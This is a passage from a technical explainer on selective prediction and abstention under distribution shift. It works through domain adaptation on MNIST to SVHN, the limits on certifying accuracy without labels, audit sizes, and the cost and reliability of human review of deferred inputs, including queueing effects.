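Domain adaptation helps the ensemble at every budget, but with 100 labels it lowers ASPEST's score by 14 to 21 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that domain adaptation may have failed to align the two datasets, but that doesn't explain why DANN added nine points to the ensemble with the same number of labels. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of domain adaptation, because the versions that used it began with 20 passes through MNIST instead of about two.

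Matching the features of two datasets is likely to cause errors when their mix of classes differs. About a fifth of SVHN's test digits are 1s, compared with roughly a tenth of MNIST's. If the features matched perfectly, the classifier would answer "1" equally often on both datasets, and it would have to misclassify close to a tenth of SVHN's digits for that reason alone.

Results on the other shifts are mixed too. With 1,000 labels, DANN and CDAN raised ASPEST's coverage by one to three points on each of the DomainNet shifts but lowered it by more than one point on FMoW.

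Chen and colleagues didn't report results for domain adaptation without SVHN labels. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes methods that adapt a trained model using only the inputs it receives in use, and warns that the model's own outputs are an unreliable guide for this. The digit classifier would be a hard case for these methods because it would learn many mistakes from its confident answers on house numbers.

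### Newer work on choosing labels and updating models

Margin sampling and diversity sampling fail in opposite ways, and later work tries to combine their strengths. Nguyen Huynh and Ta (2026), in *Improving Category-Aware Active Domain Adaptation via Uncertainty-Guided Region Coverage*, train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each category. They argue that scoring candidates one by one leads people to label many near-duplicates. Instead, they score a candidate x by how much it would help with all the unlabelled inputs x_i:

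score(x) = average over x_i of uncertainty(x_i) · (rise in similarity between x_i and its closest labelled example of the category, if x joins them)

Suppose labelling x would raise that similarity for some input from 0.2 to 0.8. If the classifier gives the input a 50% chance of belonging to the category, the uncertainty is 1 and the input adds 0.6 to the sum. If the classifier gives it a 99% chance, the uncertainty is 0.08 and the input adds only 0.05.

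Nguyen Huynh and Ta report higher accuracy than earlier methods on three benchmarks. But the "coverage" in their title refers to regions of the feature space, and they judge their method by accuracy. The Amazon reviews show that higher accuracy can come with lower coverage at a fixed accuracy target.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) treats abstention and adaptation together, for language models that choose from a list of options. It assumes that the data change repeatedly and that a batch of labelled examples may arrive after each change. The aim is to maximise coverage while keeping the error rate on answered inputs below a fixed limit with high probability. The system should update the model only if this improves accuracy on the new data without reducing it on earlier data.

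Such a check would stop many harmful updates, but it might have allowed the one on the Amazon reviews, where accuracy rose by 1.2 points and coverage fell by 4.2. A safer rule would also compare coverage at the accuracy target before and after the update.

### Conditions behind the 98.70%

Labelling some of the shifted data first requires somebody to notice the shift, as well as permission and equipment to retrain the model. Rabanser recommends that deployed systems combine abstention with shift detection or a more robust ranking.

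ASPEST also assumes that all the shifted inputs are available at the start. It chooses images to label from the full set, trains on its own predictions for that set, and is then tested on the images left unlabelled. Its final running average covers only those images. If another photograph arrived later, a working system would need to have saved the networks and run them on the new photograph. Chen and colleagues didn't test how well that works and leave streams of new data to future research. Their results apply better to transcribing a finished batch of street photographs than to reading scans as patients arrive.

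The labels in these experiments came from the datasets, and Chen and colleagues treat them as correct. They warn that human labellers' mistakes and biases could carry over to the retrained classifier and its confidence score. If people misread 2% of house numbers, as Netzer and colleagues estimated, about 20 of 1,000 labels would be wrong. The number could be higher, because images with small margins may be hard for people too.

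Both the 98.70% and the 0.08% depend on using the best threshold, and the 1,000 labelled images are a poor sample for finding it. ASPEST picked them because they were difficult and then trained its networks on them, so their error rate is an unreliable estimate of the error rate on the rest.

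## Whether an accuracy target can be trusted without labels from the shifted data

Keeping the classifier and improving its confidence score both require a threshold that meets the accuracy target on the shifted data. People who prefer these responses usually want to choose the threshold using labelled source data and unlabelled shifted inputs, because avoiding new labels is much of the appeal. People who would label first can object that nobody can tell from these data whether the answers above the threshold are right for the shifted inputs. The objection holds unless somebody knows how the shifted data relate to the source data.

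### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a digit classifier was trained on handwriting in which every 1 is a plain vertical stroke. Of 1,000 shifted digits, 800 look like the source data, and the classifier gets 760 of them right. The other 200 are vertical strokes with a long slanting flag at the top, a shape that never appears in the source data. The classifier confidently answers 7 for all 200. Those answers are right if these writers draw sevens this way, but wrong if this is how they draw ones.

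| Rule | Coverage | Selective accuracy if they are sevens | Selective accuracy if they are ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Abstain on flagged digits | 80% | 95% | 95% |

A procedure that uses only the labelled source digits and the unlabelled shifted digits will set the same threshold in both worlds, because those data are the same in both. To be sure of 90% accuracy, it can answer at most 44 of the flagged digits, for 84.4% coverage. If the flagged digits are sevens, it gives up 15.6 points of coverage unnecessarily. If the writers are consistent, labelling one flagged digit would show whether they are sevens.

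Both worlds are examples of covariate shift, because no input changes its label between the source data and the shifted data. Assuming covariate shift therefore isn't enough to trust an accuracy target without labels from the shifted data, so methods such as *Certify or Refuse* also require the two datasets to overlap.

### What the impossibility results assume

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a general condition. It assumes complete knowledge of the labeled source data and of the shifted inputs, but not of the shifted labels. The accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the shifted data can then be determined if and only if that knowledge, together with assumptions about the shift, leaves only one possible relationship between inputs and correct labels. In general, finding the accuracy is as hard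 as finding the best classifier.

Covariate shift meets the condition when every shifted input could also occur in the source data. Label shift, in which the mix of classes changes but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, also meets it. But the user has to know which shift has occurred, because no single method works for both.

For example, suppose half the patients in the source data are ill, and a spot shows on the X-rays of 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. A classifier that answers "ill" whenever it finds a spot has 85% accuracy. At a new hospital, 66% of the X-rays show a spot, up from 45%. There are two ways to explain the increase:

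- **Covariate shift:** A patient with a spot is as likely to be ill as before. Accuracy rises to 86.5%.
- **Label shift:** Spots are as common among ill patients as before, so 80% of the new patients must be ill. Accuracy falls to 82%.

With an accuracy target of 85%, the classifier could classify every X-ray in the first case but would have to abstain on some in the second. The unlabelled X-rays are consistent with both cases, so they can't be used to tell which one holds.

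Ben David, Lu and colleagues had already studied, in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), what one has to assume in order to learn from a labelled source sample and an unlabelled shifted one. They considered assumptions such as that the inputs in the two datasets have similar distributions, and that a single classifier does well on both. In the flagged-digit example such a classifier exists in either world, but nobody can identify it without labels. The similarity of the inputs does limit the change in accuracy to 20 points, because only 200 of the 1,000 digits are unfamiliar. The inputs in MNIST and SVHN are not similar in this way.

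Even under strong assumptions, the amount of data needed may be too large. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that the required sample size can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, though most of the sample can be unlabelled shifted inputs.

The newest of these results, from *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026), concerns classifiers that return a set of possible labels instead of abstaining. The set must contain the correct label for at least a target share of the inputs in every class, such as 90%. The shift can be of any kind, including one that changes the correct label of an input. As in the flagged-digits example, the proof uses two worlds with identical source data and identical unlabelled inputs. Any method that meets the target in both worlds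 without new labels must return unnecessarily large sets in one of them.

Returning every possible label each time would always satisfy the requirement, just as abstaining on everything never produces a mistake, but a useful procedure needs labeled examples. For K classes and thresholds accurate to within ε, Han and colleagues prove that the number of labeled examples has to grow in proportion to K · log K / ε² in the worst case, so halving ε quadruples it. Their procedure sets no limit on a class's scores until it has at least log(δ/2K) / log(1 − α) labeled examples of that class, where α is the permitted failure rate and 1 − δ the confidence level. With ten digits, α = 10% and δ = 5%, that is 57 examples per digit, or 570 in all. The two-world argument also applies to selective accuracy, but these numbers don't, because selective accuracy is a single average over the answered inputs.

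### Abstaining on whatever the source data leave open

A classifier can still limit its mistakes under an arbitrary change in the inputs if it may abstain. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove this for a procedure called Rejectron. It needs labelled source data and a batch of unlabelled shifted inputs:

1. Train a classifier h on the source data.
2. Search for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on every source input but disagrees with it on more than a small share ε of the shifted inputs, counting only those that h still answers.
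3. If the search succeeds, abstain wherever the two disagree and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The proof assumes that the correct labelling never changes and that some classifier of this type reproduces it exactly. That perfect classifier is among the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the shifted inputs, the perfect classifier would disagree with it there, and the search would continue. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

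One candidate classifies the flagged digits as sevens and another classifies them as ones, while both agree on all the source digits. Rejectron would therefore abstain on all 200 flagged digits.

For n source inputs and n shifted ones, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

- wrong answers, as a share of all shifted inputs ≤ 2ε*
- abstentions, as a share of source inputs ≤ ε*
- where ε* = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

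Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible this type of classifier is. Even for d = 10 and δ = 5%, limiting wrong answers to 10% of the shifted inputs takes about 440,000 labelled source inputs and as many unlabelled shifted ones. A neural network typically has a far larger d, so the formula gives no useful limit with a dataset the size of MNIST.

The limit also differs from an accuracy target because it applies to wrong answers as a share of all inputs, including those on which the classifier abstains. If 5% of all inputs get a wrong answer and coverage is 20%, a quarter of the answers are wrong. Guaranteeing 90% selective accuracy at coverage c requires a limit of c/10, which takes much more data when coverage is low.

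Coverage on the shifted data has no guaranteed minimum. Goldwasser and colleagues can only show that

abstentions on shifted data ≤ abstentions on source data + distance between the two distributions

where the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For MNIST and SVHN it is close to 1, so Rejectron could abstain on every photograph. The guarantee is better for familiar inputs. If Rejectron abstains on 1% of the source data, then among shifted inputs that are at most five times as common as in the source data, its abstentions amount to no more than 5% of the shifted data.

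Goldwasser and colleagues tested a variant that needs no labels to decide where to abstain. They trained it on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mix that included capitals. It kept accuracy high and abstained mostly on the capitals. The problem is harder when even the best available classifier makes mistakes. If that classifier errs on a share η of both datasets, no method can guarantee that mistakes and abstentions together stay below the order of √η. When η is 1%, √η is 10%.

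Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extend Rejectron to sequences of decisions such as driving. Their system imitates an expert and stops at the first step where another policy that fits the demonstrations would act differently. They point out that if the expert never encountered the new situations during training, no amount of that data can determine what the expert would do there, so a system that has to be safe must stop.

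### Accepting or rejecting a whole dataset

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) gives a procedure that compares the source and shifted samples, then accepts or rejects the shifted dataset as a whole. If it accepts, it certifies that a classifier has low error on the shifted data. It must accept with high probability when the inputs have the same distribution in both datasets. It may also accept some datasets whose distribution has shifted, but it doesn't have to.

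If the test fails, coverage drops to zero. With the flagged digits, the procedure could reject all 1,000 inputs because 200 are unfamiliar, while a system that abstains on individual inputs could answer the other 800. The proofs also assume a simple, known source distribution, such as a Gaussian, and simple classifiers, such as decision trees or a single flat boundary between two classes. Neither condition holds for a neural network trained on MNIST, so the result is mainly evidence that such a certificate can exist.

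### Estimating accuracy from confidence scores

Other methods estimate accuracy without guaranteeing it. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which sets a score threshold so that the share of source inputs below it equals the classifier's error rate on the source data. The share of shifted inputs below the same threshold is the estimated error rate on the shifted data. For example, if a classifier makes 60 mistakes on 10,000 source images, ATC sets the threshold so that 60 of those images fall below it. If 3,000 of 10,000 shifted images fall below that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

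ATC and four other methods were used to estimate the accuracy of a network trained on MNIST on three other digit collections, including SVHN. Across several versions, ATC's estimates were off by an average of 2.4 to 5.0 percentage points, and those of the other four methods by 14.6 to 24.4. One of the four measured how often two separately trained networks disagree, which misses any mistake they share. Since these are averages over three collections, ATC could have been off by 7 to 15 points on SVHN if it was exactly right on the other two.

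ATC was also accurate on two of the shifts that Chen and colleagues used, with an average error of about 3 points on satellite images and 1.6 on Amazon reviews. Its average errors were larger, from 6.6 to 21.7 points, when the classes stayed the same but contained new subtypes, such as new breeds in a class of animals. Garg and colleagues stress that ATC must fail on some shifts, which follows from their theorem.

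Even a perfect ATC estimate wouldn't give a threshold, because ATC estimates accuracy on all inputs rather than on the answered ones. On SVHN the estimate would be 24.68%, from which we can calculate the coverage limit of 27.42%. But we can't tell from this that softmax response reaches only 0.08% coverage. To estimate selective accuracy, a method has to identify mistakes among the highest-scoring inputs, where we would expect hardly any from the scores.

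### How often thresholds fail in practice

The preprint *SHIFT-JEV* (October 2026) measured how well thresholds from one set of data hold on others. Its experiments used three small language models that choose from a list of options: Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. There were ten shifted test sets:

- three new subjects, namely questions from bank customers, financial news on Twitter, and exam questions
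- two news collections with a changed mix of categories
- requests that often fitted none of the options
- four changes to the list of options, which were to reorder it, reword it, add a near-duplicate or remove the correct option

The last of these makes every answer wrong, so the main results exclude it. Each Qwen model had 27 tests, from nine test sets and three training runs, with a permitted error of 10%. Two methods used labelled examples from the source data and two other datasets to certify a threshold, much as Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure does. The first ranked inputs by the highest class probability, and the second by a learned score that combined that probability with the margin, the spread of the probabilities and the number of options. A third method built conformal prediction sets and answered only if the set contained a single option.

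In each cell, the first number is for Qwen3-0.6B and the second for Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Average coverage | Average error on answered inputs | Tests above 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score | 37.9%, 55.8% | 6.4%, 4.8% | 5, 3 |
| Maximum probability | 43.4%, 55.5% | 16.0%, 7.7% | 15, 5 |
| Conformal sets | 53.6%, 73.8% | 24.5%, 12.1% | 14, 9 |

The learned score was clearly safer on the smaller model. On the larger one, it had about the same coverage as maximum probability and two fewer failures, a difference too small to mean much when the tests share the same questions. The full SHIFT-JEV method adds more signals and chooses between thresholds according to how unfamiliar an input is. It exceeded the limit in 4 and 6 tests on the two models, so the additions didn't help. On Phi-4-mini, which the team tested once without fine-tuning, the error rate with maximum probability never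 exceeded 10%. Conformal sets did badly partly because they guarantee how often the set contains the correct option, not how often a single remaining option is right.

The three to five failures in 27 weren't spread evenly across the nine test sets. The average may look close to the 10% chance of failure that the certificate accepted, but a user with exam questions would have had an unsafe threshold almost every time. In simulated streams of data from one training run, Qwen3-0.6B with the learned score answered 18.2% of the exam questions and got 27.3% of those wrong. It exceeded the error limit in 98% of these streams, and Qwen3-4B did so in all of them. Neither model answered any of the bank or Twitter questions, so those tests couldn't fail.

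Stricter error limits didn't solve the problem. With 5% permitted error, the full method never exceeded the limit, but its coverage was 0.0% on the smaller model and 1.4% on the larger one. Confidence was also a poor guide to whether the correct option was missing. When it was removed, the models using the learned score still answered 64% and 83% of the questions, all wrongly.

Monitoring can detect some shifts without labels. Tests based on confidence or on unfamiliar inputs detected a changed mix of categories in at most 1% of streams, because each input still looked ordinary. A test that compared how often the model gave each answer detected it in 95% and 99% of streams, but it also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of streams without a shift. An alarm shows that the data have changed but doesn't show whether the answers are still right. A system that switched to a stricter threshold after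 an alarm still exceeded the limit on exam questions in 44% of streams with the smaller model and 84% with the larger one.

### How many answers to audit

The direct way to check an accuracy target is to label a random sample of the inputs that the classifier answers. If the classifier's selective accuracy were below 90%, the chance of n right answers in a row would be less than 0.9ⁿ. That limit is 5.2% for 28 answers and 4.7% for 29, so 29 right answers in a row are enough for 95% confidence that selective accuracy is at least 90%.

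The unadapted digit classifier can't pass even this test, because it answers only about 21 of SVHN's test images, a coverage of 0.08%. Finding 29 that it answers would take about 36,000 images, more than the whole test set contains.

An audit of 29 answers also often rejects classifiers that meet the target, because it allows no mistakes. A classifier with 95% selective accuracy would pass only 23% of the time. Larger audits can allow some mistakes, and the next table gives the smallest sample for each number allowed, at the same 90% target and 95% confidence.

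| Mistakes allowed | Answers to check | Chance of passing if selective accuracy is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% |
| 5 | 103 | 59% |
| 10 | 167 | 78% |

Such a classifier needs an audit of roughly 240 answers to have a 90% chance of passing. The auditors have to fix the audit's size in advance, because checking after every label and stopping at the first favourable count makes a false pass more likely. If they compare several thresholds, each one needs a stricter test, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure.

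A classifier whose selective accuracy is exactly 90% passes the audit at most 5% of the time, however large the sample, because the test is designed that way. Figures such as ASPEST's 98.70% coverage on SVHN come from the lowest threshold that still meets the target, so a team that wanted an audit to confirm 90% accuracy would have to raise the threshold and give up some coverage. The audit would require checking only 167 answers, less than 1% of the roughly 24,700 that the adapted classifier gives. It would need new labels, because the 1,000 images labelled for retraining aren't a random sample.

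### Why deferral hides mistakes

A system with deferral produces new labels every day, but only for the inputs the classifier declines. Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 inputs, answers 6,000 and defers the 4,000 that fall below its threshold. People label those 4,000, but nobody checks the 6,000 answers. The selective accuracy can't be determined from these labels, because they would be the same whether it was 95% or 75%.

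Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, give the example of hospitals that learn whether a patient had a condition only if a doctor ordered a follow-up test. They study how to estimate a model's error in a new population when earlier decisions have hidden some source labels. Their basic formula multiplies each labelled source example's loss by two weights:

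average loss on shifted data = average over source data of w(x) · D / π(x) · L

Here L is the loss, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and w(x) is the density ratio from the section on reweighting. D is 1 if the example has a label and 0 if it doesn't, and π(x) is the chance that an example like x gets a label. If one in five similar patients had the follow-up test, each tested patient counts five times. On intensive-care records, a refined version of this estimate tracked the true error more closely than methods that corrected only for the shift or only for the missing labels.

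The formula requires covariate shift, a bounded density ratio and labels that depend only on the recorded inputs. It also requires π(x) to be above zero everywhere. A fixed deferral threshold breaks that last condition because inputs above it never get labels, and reweighting the deferred inputs can't make up for this.

A random audit of the answered inputs makes it possible to estimate their accuracy. If people already label the 4,000 deferred inputs and also label a random 3% of the 6,000 answered ones, they check 180 more inputs, an increase of 4.5%. Each audited answer represents about 33 answers. If 9 of the 180 are wrong, the estimate is 300 mistakes in 6,000 answers, or 95% selective accuracy, which is above the 90% target. The result applies only to data like those in the sample, so the audit has to continue for as long as the system is in use.

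## What human review costs and how far it can be relied on

Deferral turns lost coverage into work for people, and labelling images for retraining adds to that work. If people label M of N images for training and the classifier then has coverage c on the rest,

images people handle = M + (1 − c) · (N − M)

With a 90% accuracy target on SVHN, people label 1,000 of the 26,032 test images for training, and ASPEST defers about 325 of the rest to them, so they handle about 1,325 images. Chen and colleagues count the work the same way and report it as 5.09% of the test set. The next table gives the count for each labelling budget.

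| Training labels | Coverage on the rest | Deferred images | Images people handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | 26,011 | 26,011 |
| 100 | 52.10% | 12,421 | 12,521 |
| 500 | 89.22% | 2,752 | 3,252 |
| 1,000 | 98.70% | 325 | 1,325 |

The first labels save the most work. Each of the first 100 labels reduces the total by about 135 images, each of the next 400 by 23, and each of the last 500 by 4. After 1,000 labels, only 325 images are still deferred, so more labelling would soon take more work than it saved.

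### Mistakes among the accepted answers

The four systems in that table differ in overall accuracy. Each classifier answer accepted without review saves people work, but if exactly 90% of those answers are right, one in ten is a mistake that nobody corrects. If reviewers are always right, adapting with 1,000 labels saves people from reviewing 24,686 images but adds about 2,469 mistakes compared with no adaptation.

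| Training labels | Images people handle | Wrong answers accepted | Whole-system accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26,011 | 2 | 99.99% |
| 100 | 12,521 | 1,351 | 94.8% |
| 500 | 3,252 | 2,278 | 91.2% |
| 1,000 | 1,325 | 2,471 | 90.5% |
| 1,000, with a stricter threshold | 3,503 | 1,370 | 94.7% |

The last row allows a fairer comparison. Chen and colleagues report that with 1,000 labels, selective accuracy is 93.92% when the classifier has to answer at least 90% of the images. People then handle 3,503 images, down from 12,521 with 100 labels, and whole-system accuracy is almost the same, at 94.7%.

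The stricter threshold also looks better than the 500-label system. People handle 251 more images, and the system makes 908 fewer mistakes.

### Requiring 90% from the whole system

An operator might only require 90% whole-system accuracy, meaning that 90% of all final answers are right, whether they come from the classifier or a reviewer. If reviewers were perfect, the classifier could then be wrong on up to 10% of all images. When coverage is low, this is a much weaker requirement than 90% selective accuracy.

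Even the unadapted digit classifier could then do some of the work. If it answered a random share c of the images, it would get 75.32% of them wrong, so

0.7532 · c ≤ 0.10, which gives c ≤ 13.3%

With a perfect confidence score, the classifier could give all its correct answers, covering 24.68% of the images, and wrong answers for another 10%, for a total coverage of 34.68%. The 90% accuracy target limits coverage to 27.42%.

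With random deferral, though, the classifier would answer 3,456 images and get 2,603 of them wrong. The 90% average would be of little use to the people whose house numbers it read. Whole-system accuracy is a reasonable requirement if all mistakes go into one total, as in a traffic count, but not if each answer has to be reliable by itself.

The two requirements no longer conflict if the accuracy target equals the reviewers' accuracy, because whole-system accuracy is then the same however many inputs the classifier answers. The Street View project in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* set its target at 98% to match human accuracy. Chen and colleagues' 90% target is well below human accuracy on SVHN, so whole-system accuracy falls as coverage rises.

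### A price for each kind of work

Adding up the costs requires a price for a review (R), a training label (L) and a wrong answer that the system accepts (E), plus the one-off cost of retraining (F):

total cost = L · training labels + R · deferred inputs + E · wrong answers accepted + F

Sending everything to people costs N · R, which on SVHN is almost the same as keeping the unadapted classifier. If the retrained classifier has coverage c and selective accuracy s, labelling first is cheaper when

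c · (N − M) · (R − (1 − s) · E) > M · (L − R) + F

The left side is the saving on the inputs the classifier answers, minus the cost of its mistakes. The right side is what labelling and retraining cost beyond ordinary review.

If a training label costs the same as a review and retraining is free, the right side is zero. Labelling first is then cheaper as long as a mistake costs less than R / (1 − s), which equals the cost of 10 reviews at 90% selective accuracy and about 16 at 93.92%. An operator whose mistakes cost more would raise the threshold further. There is room to do so, because ASPEST's selective accuracy averages 98.06% over all levels of coverage.

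If a mistake counts as five reviews, a label as two and retraining as 3,000, the right side comes to 4,000 reviews. At the stricter threshold, each answer saves 1 − 0.0608 × 5 = 0.70 reviews. Labelling 1,000 images is then worthwhile for batches of more than about 7,400, assuming that adaptation works as well on a smaller batch. On the full SVHN test set, it would save the equivalent of about 11,700 reviews.

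The 90% accuracy target is a poor choice at these prices. Moving from the stricter threshold to the one that just meets 90% avoids 2,178 reviews but adds 1,101 mistakes, so it saves money only if a mistake costs less than about two reviews.

Savings are much smaller on most of the other shifts Chen and colleagues tested. The next table compares an ensemble that uses no new labels with ASPEST using 1,000 new labels, at each shift's accuracy target.

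| Shift | Inputs | People handle, no labels | People handle, 1,000 labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to SVHN | 26,032 | 26,001 | 1,325 | 24,675 |
| FMoW | 22,108 | 13,800 | 9,473 | 4,327 |
| DomainNet, sketches | 20,916 | 18,845 | 16,849 | 1,996 |
| DomainNet, paintings | 21,850 | 16,947 | 15,074 | 1,873 |
| DomainNet, clip art | 14,604 | 10,785 | 9,165 | 1,620 |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | 30,000 | 13,008 | 11,631 | 1,377 |
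| Otto | 12,376 | 3,999 | 2,797 | 1,201 |
| Amazon Review | 22,500 | 14,443 | 13,694 | 749 |

If retraining costs as much as 3,000 reviews, it is worthwhile only on SVHN and FMoW, even ignoring the extra mistakes. The other six datasets would need larger batches to make it worthwhile. On the Amazon reviews, ordinary retraining of the ensemble on 1,000 random labels would increase the work to 15,373 reviews, 930 more than with no labels.

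Counting inputs can also exaggerate the time saved, because the inputs a classifier defers tend to be the slow ones. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied a system that sorts wildlife photographs from automatic cameras into those with and without an animal. It defers about 1,000 of 109,000 photographs a month, which they estimate takes people at most 3 hours to review, compared with 302 hours for the full set. Both figures assume ten seconds per photograph, but they estimate that an easy one takes about one second. If the deferred photographs took ten seconds each and the rest took one, reviewing everything would take roughly 33 hours, and the system would save about 30 hours, a tenth of the saving they report.

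### Reviewers who make mistakes

Let h be the reviewers' accuracy and c the share of all inputs that the classifier answers. Then

whole-system accuracy = c · s + (1 − c) · h

If reviewers are 98.0% accurate, as Netzer and colleagues estimated for people on SVHN, whole-system accuracy is 98.0% without adaptation and 93.8%, 91.0% and 90.4% with 100, 500 and 1,000 labels. These figures ignore any harm that wrong training labels do to the classifier. Accepting an answer from the classifier adds only h − s mistakes on average, because a reviewer would have made some too. The break-even cost of a mistake therefore rises from 10 times the cost of a review to 1 / (0.98 − 0.90) = 12.5 times. If reviewers are no more accurate than the classifier on the inputs it answers, reviewing those inputs wastes money however much a mistake costs.

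The same comparison can be made for each input. If h(x) is the reviewer's chance of being right on x and r(x), as before, is the classifier's, deferring x is worthwhile if

(h(x) − r(x)) · E > R

Suppose a mistake costs as much as ten human reviews. On a sharp photograph, the classifier has an 80% chance of being right and a person has a 98% chance. A review therefore prevents 0.18 mistakes on average, which is worth 1.8 reviews, so the system should defer. On a badly blurred photograph, the chances are 55% and 60%, so a review is worth only half its cost and the system should not defer. A confidence threshold would defer the blurred photograph first. Keeping blurred photographs lowers the system's selective accuracy, so deferring only when a review is worth its cost can conflict with an accuracy target.

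Learning such a rule from data is called learning to defer. These methods need to know how well people do on different inputs, which usually requires a record of past human decisions. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most of them learn the rule offline, before deployment. After a shift, r(x) may be badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs, and a record from the source data may be of little use for predicting how well people handle the new ones.

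In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang and Montreuil (2026) instead update the rule during use and let the available reviewers and their accuracy change over time. Their system gets feedback only on whether the chosen classifier or person was right, not on how the others would have done.

### How accurate people are on deferred inputs

People can be far less accurate on the inputs a classifier defers than their average accuracy suggests. In Bondi and colleagues' data, individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of the photographs used to set the thresholds. In a separate experiment, 198 people recruited online looked at 80 photographs that the system had deferred. Without any information about the system, they got 58.4% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

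Harder photographs explain only part of that drop. The online participants had less practice than the volunteers, and Bondi and colleagues picked the photographs so that the classifier was right on half of them. Still, participants who didn't see the classifier's answer did worse on the photographs it got wrong, answering 50.5% of those correctly, compared with 66.3% of the ones it got right.

Each participant judged 20 photographs in each of four conditions, which differed in what the screen showed. Telling people only that the classifier had deferred raised their accuracy to 61.9%, perhaps because they looked more carefully. Showing them its answer lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. People who saw the classifier's answer without a deferral notice gained 5.1 points where it was right and lost 8.7 where it was wrong. Bondi and colleagues attribute the larger loss to overlap in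 which photographs people and the classifier find difficult. People already agree with many of the classifier's right answers, so its wrong answers can change their minds more often.

Even in the best condition, people were right 61.9% of the time and the classifier 50%, so each review prevented only about 0.12 mistakes on average. At that rate, a review is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than eight reviews. On SVHN, a person with 98% accuracy prevents about 0.73 mistakes per deferred image, because most of those images are easy for people and hard only for this classifier. That probably changes with adaptation, since the 325 images still deferred after 1,000 labels likely include many that people also find hard.

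Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the common assumption that people decide on a deferred case as they would without a computer. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of the three. Each clinician first handled three patients alone, then six with a classifier that scored all three conditions. For about half the clinicians, the system withheld its wrong scores and a few right ones, and told them it was deferring to them.

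These are the results for the conditions where the classifier's score was wrong or withheld:

| | Treatment accuracy | Missed treatments | Unneeded treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Clinician sees the classifier's score | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Classifier abstains | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Abstaining removed the unneeded treatments that the wrong scores had caused, but clinicians still missed as many necessary treatments as they had with those scores. The seven-point difference in accuracy between working alone and receiving an abstention could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. That rise was 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and 2 points among those who had, though Jabbour and colleagues treat this split as exploratory.

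A deferral notice helped in one study and did some harm in the other, which may be due to what else people saw. The wildlife system either showed or withheld a single answer per photograph, while the clinicians could see scores for some conditions next to a blank for another. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the blank as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The wildlife study is the closer match for digits, which also have one answer per image. In either case, h has to be measured with people using the actual screens on inputs the system actually defers.

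### When deferrals outnumber reviewers

So far a deferred input has always found somebody to review it. Suppose instead that 1,000 scans arrive per hour, the classifier defers 10% of them, and two reviewers each need an average of one minute per scan. They can handle 120 an hour and receive 100. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) models this with a standard queue, in which scans arrive at random and review times vary at random. The share of capacity in use is

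ρ = arrivals per hour · deferral rate / (number of reviewers · reviews per hour each)

and the queue is stable only if ρ is below 1. For two reviewers, queueing theory gives an average wait of ρ² / (1 − ρ²) times the average review time. Now let a shift gradually raise the deferral rate:

| Deferral rate | Reviews needed per hour | Capacity in use | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 83% | 2.3 minutes |
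| 11% | 110 | 92% | 5.3 minutes |
| 11.5% | 115 | 96% | 11.3 minutes |
| 11.9% | 119 | 99% | 59 minutes |
| 14% | 140 | 117% | keeps growing |

A rise of 1.5 points in the deferral rate makes the average wait five times as long. At a 14% deferral rate, the backlog grows by 20 scans an hour and reaches 160 after an eight-hour day. By Little's law, the wait for a new scan is the backlog divided by the rate at which reviewers clear it, so a scan arriving then would wait an hour and 20 minutes. With a shift as severe as MNIST to SVHN, the reviewers would receive 999 scans an hour. After eight hours the backlog would be about 7,000 scans, which would take the two reviewers 59 hours to clear. Keeping up with the incoming scans would take 17 reviewers.

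Waiting also adds to the cost of review. If each minute of waiting costs a tenth as much as a review, the average total cost per review is 1.23 times the cost of the review alone at a deferral rate of 10%, and 2.13 times at 11.5%. An additional deferral costs more than this average because it also delays everything behind it.

*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a system for moderating users' posts that sends a post to human review only if the expected loss from relying on the classifier outweighs the added congestion. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, with a penalty for deferral that depends on the state of the queue. Both systems learn from the reviewers' verdicts, so a shift that lengthens the queue can delay the labels needed to adapt to it.

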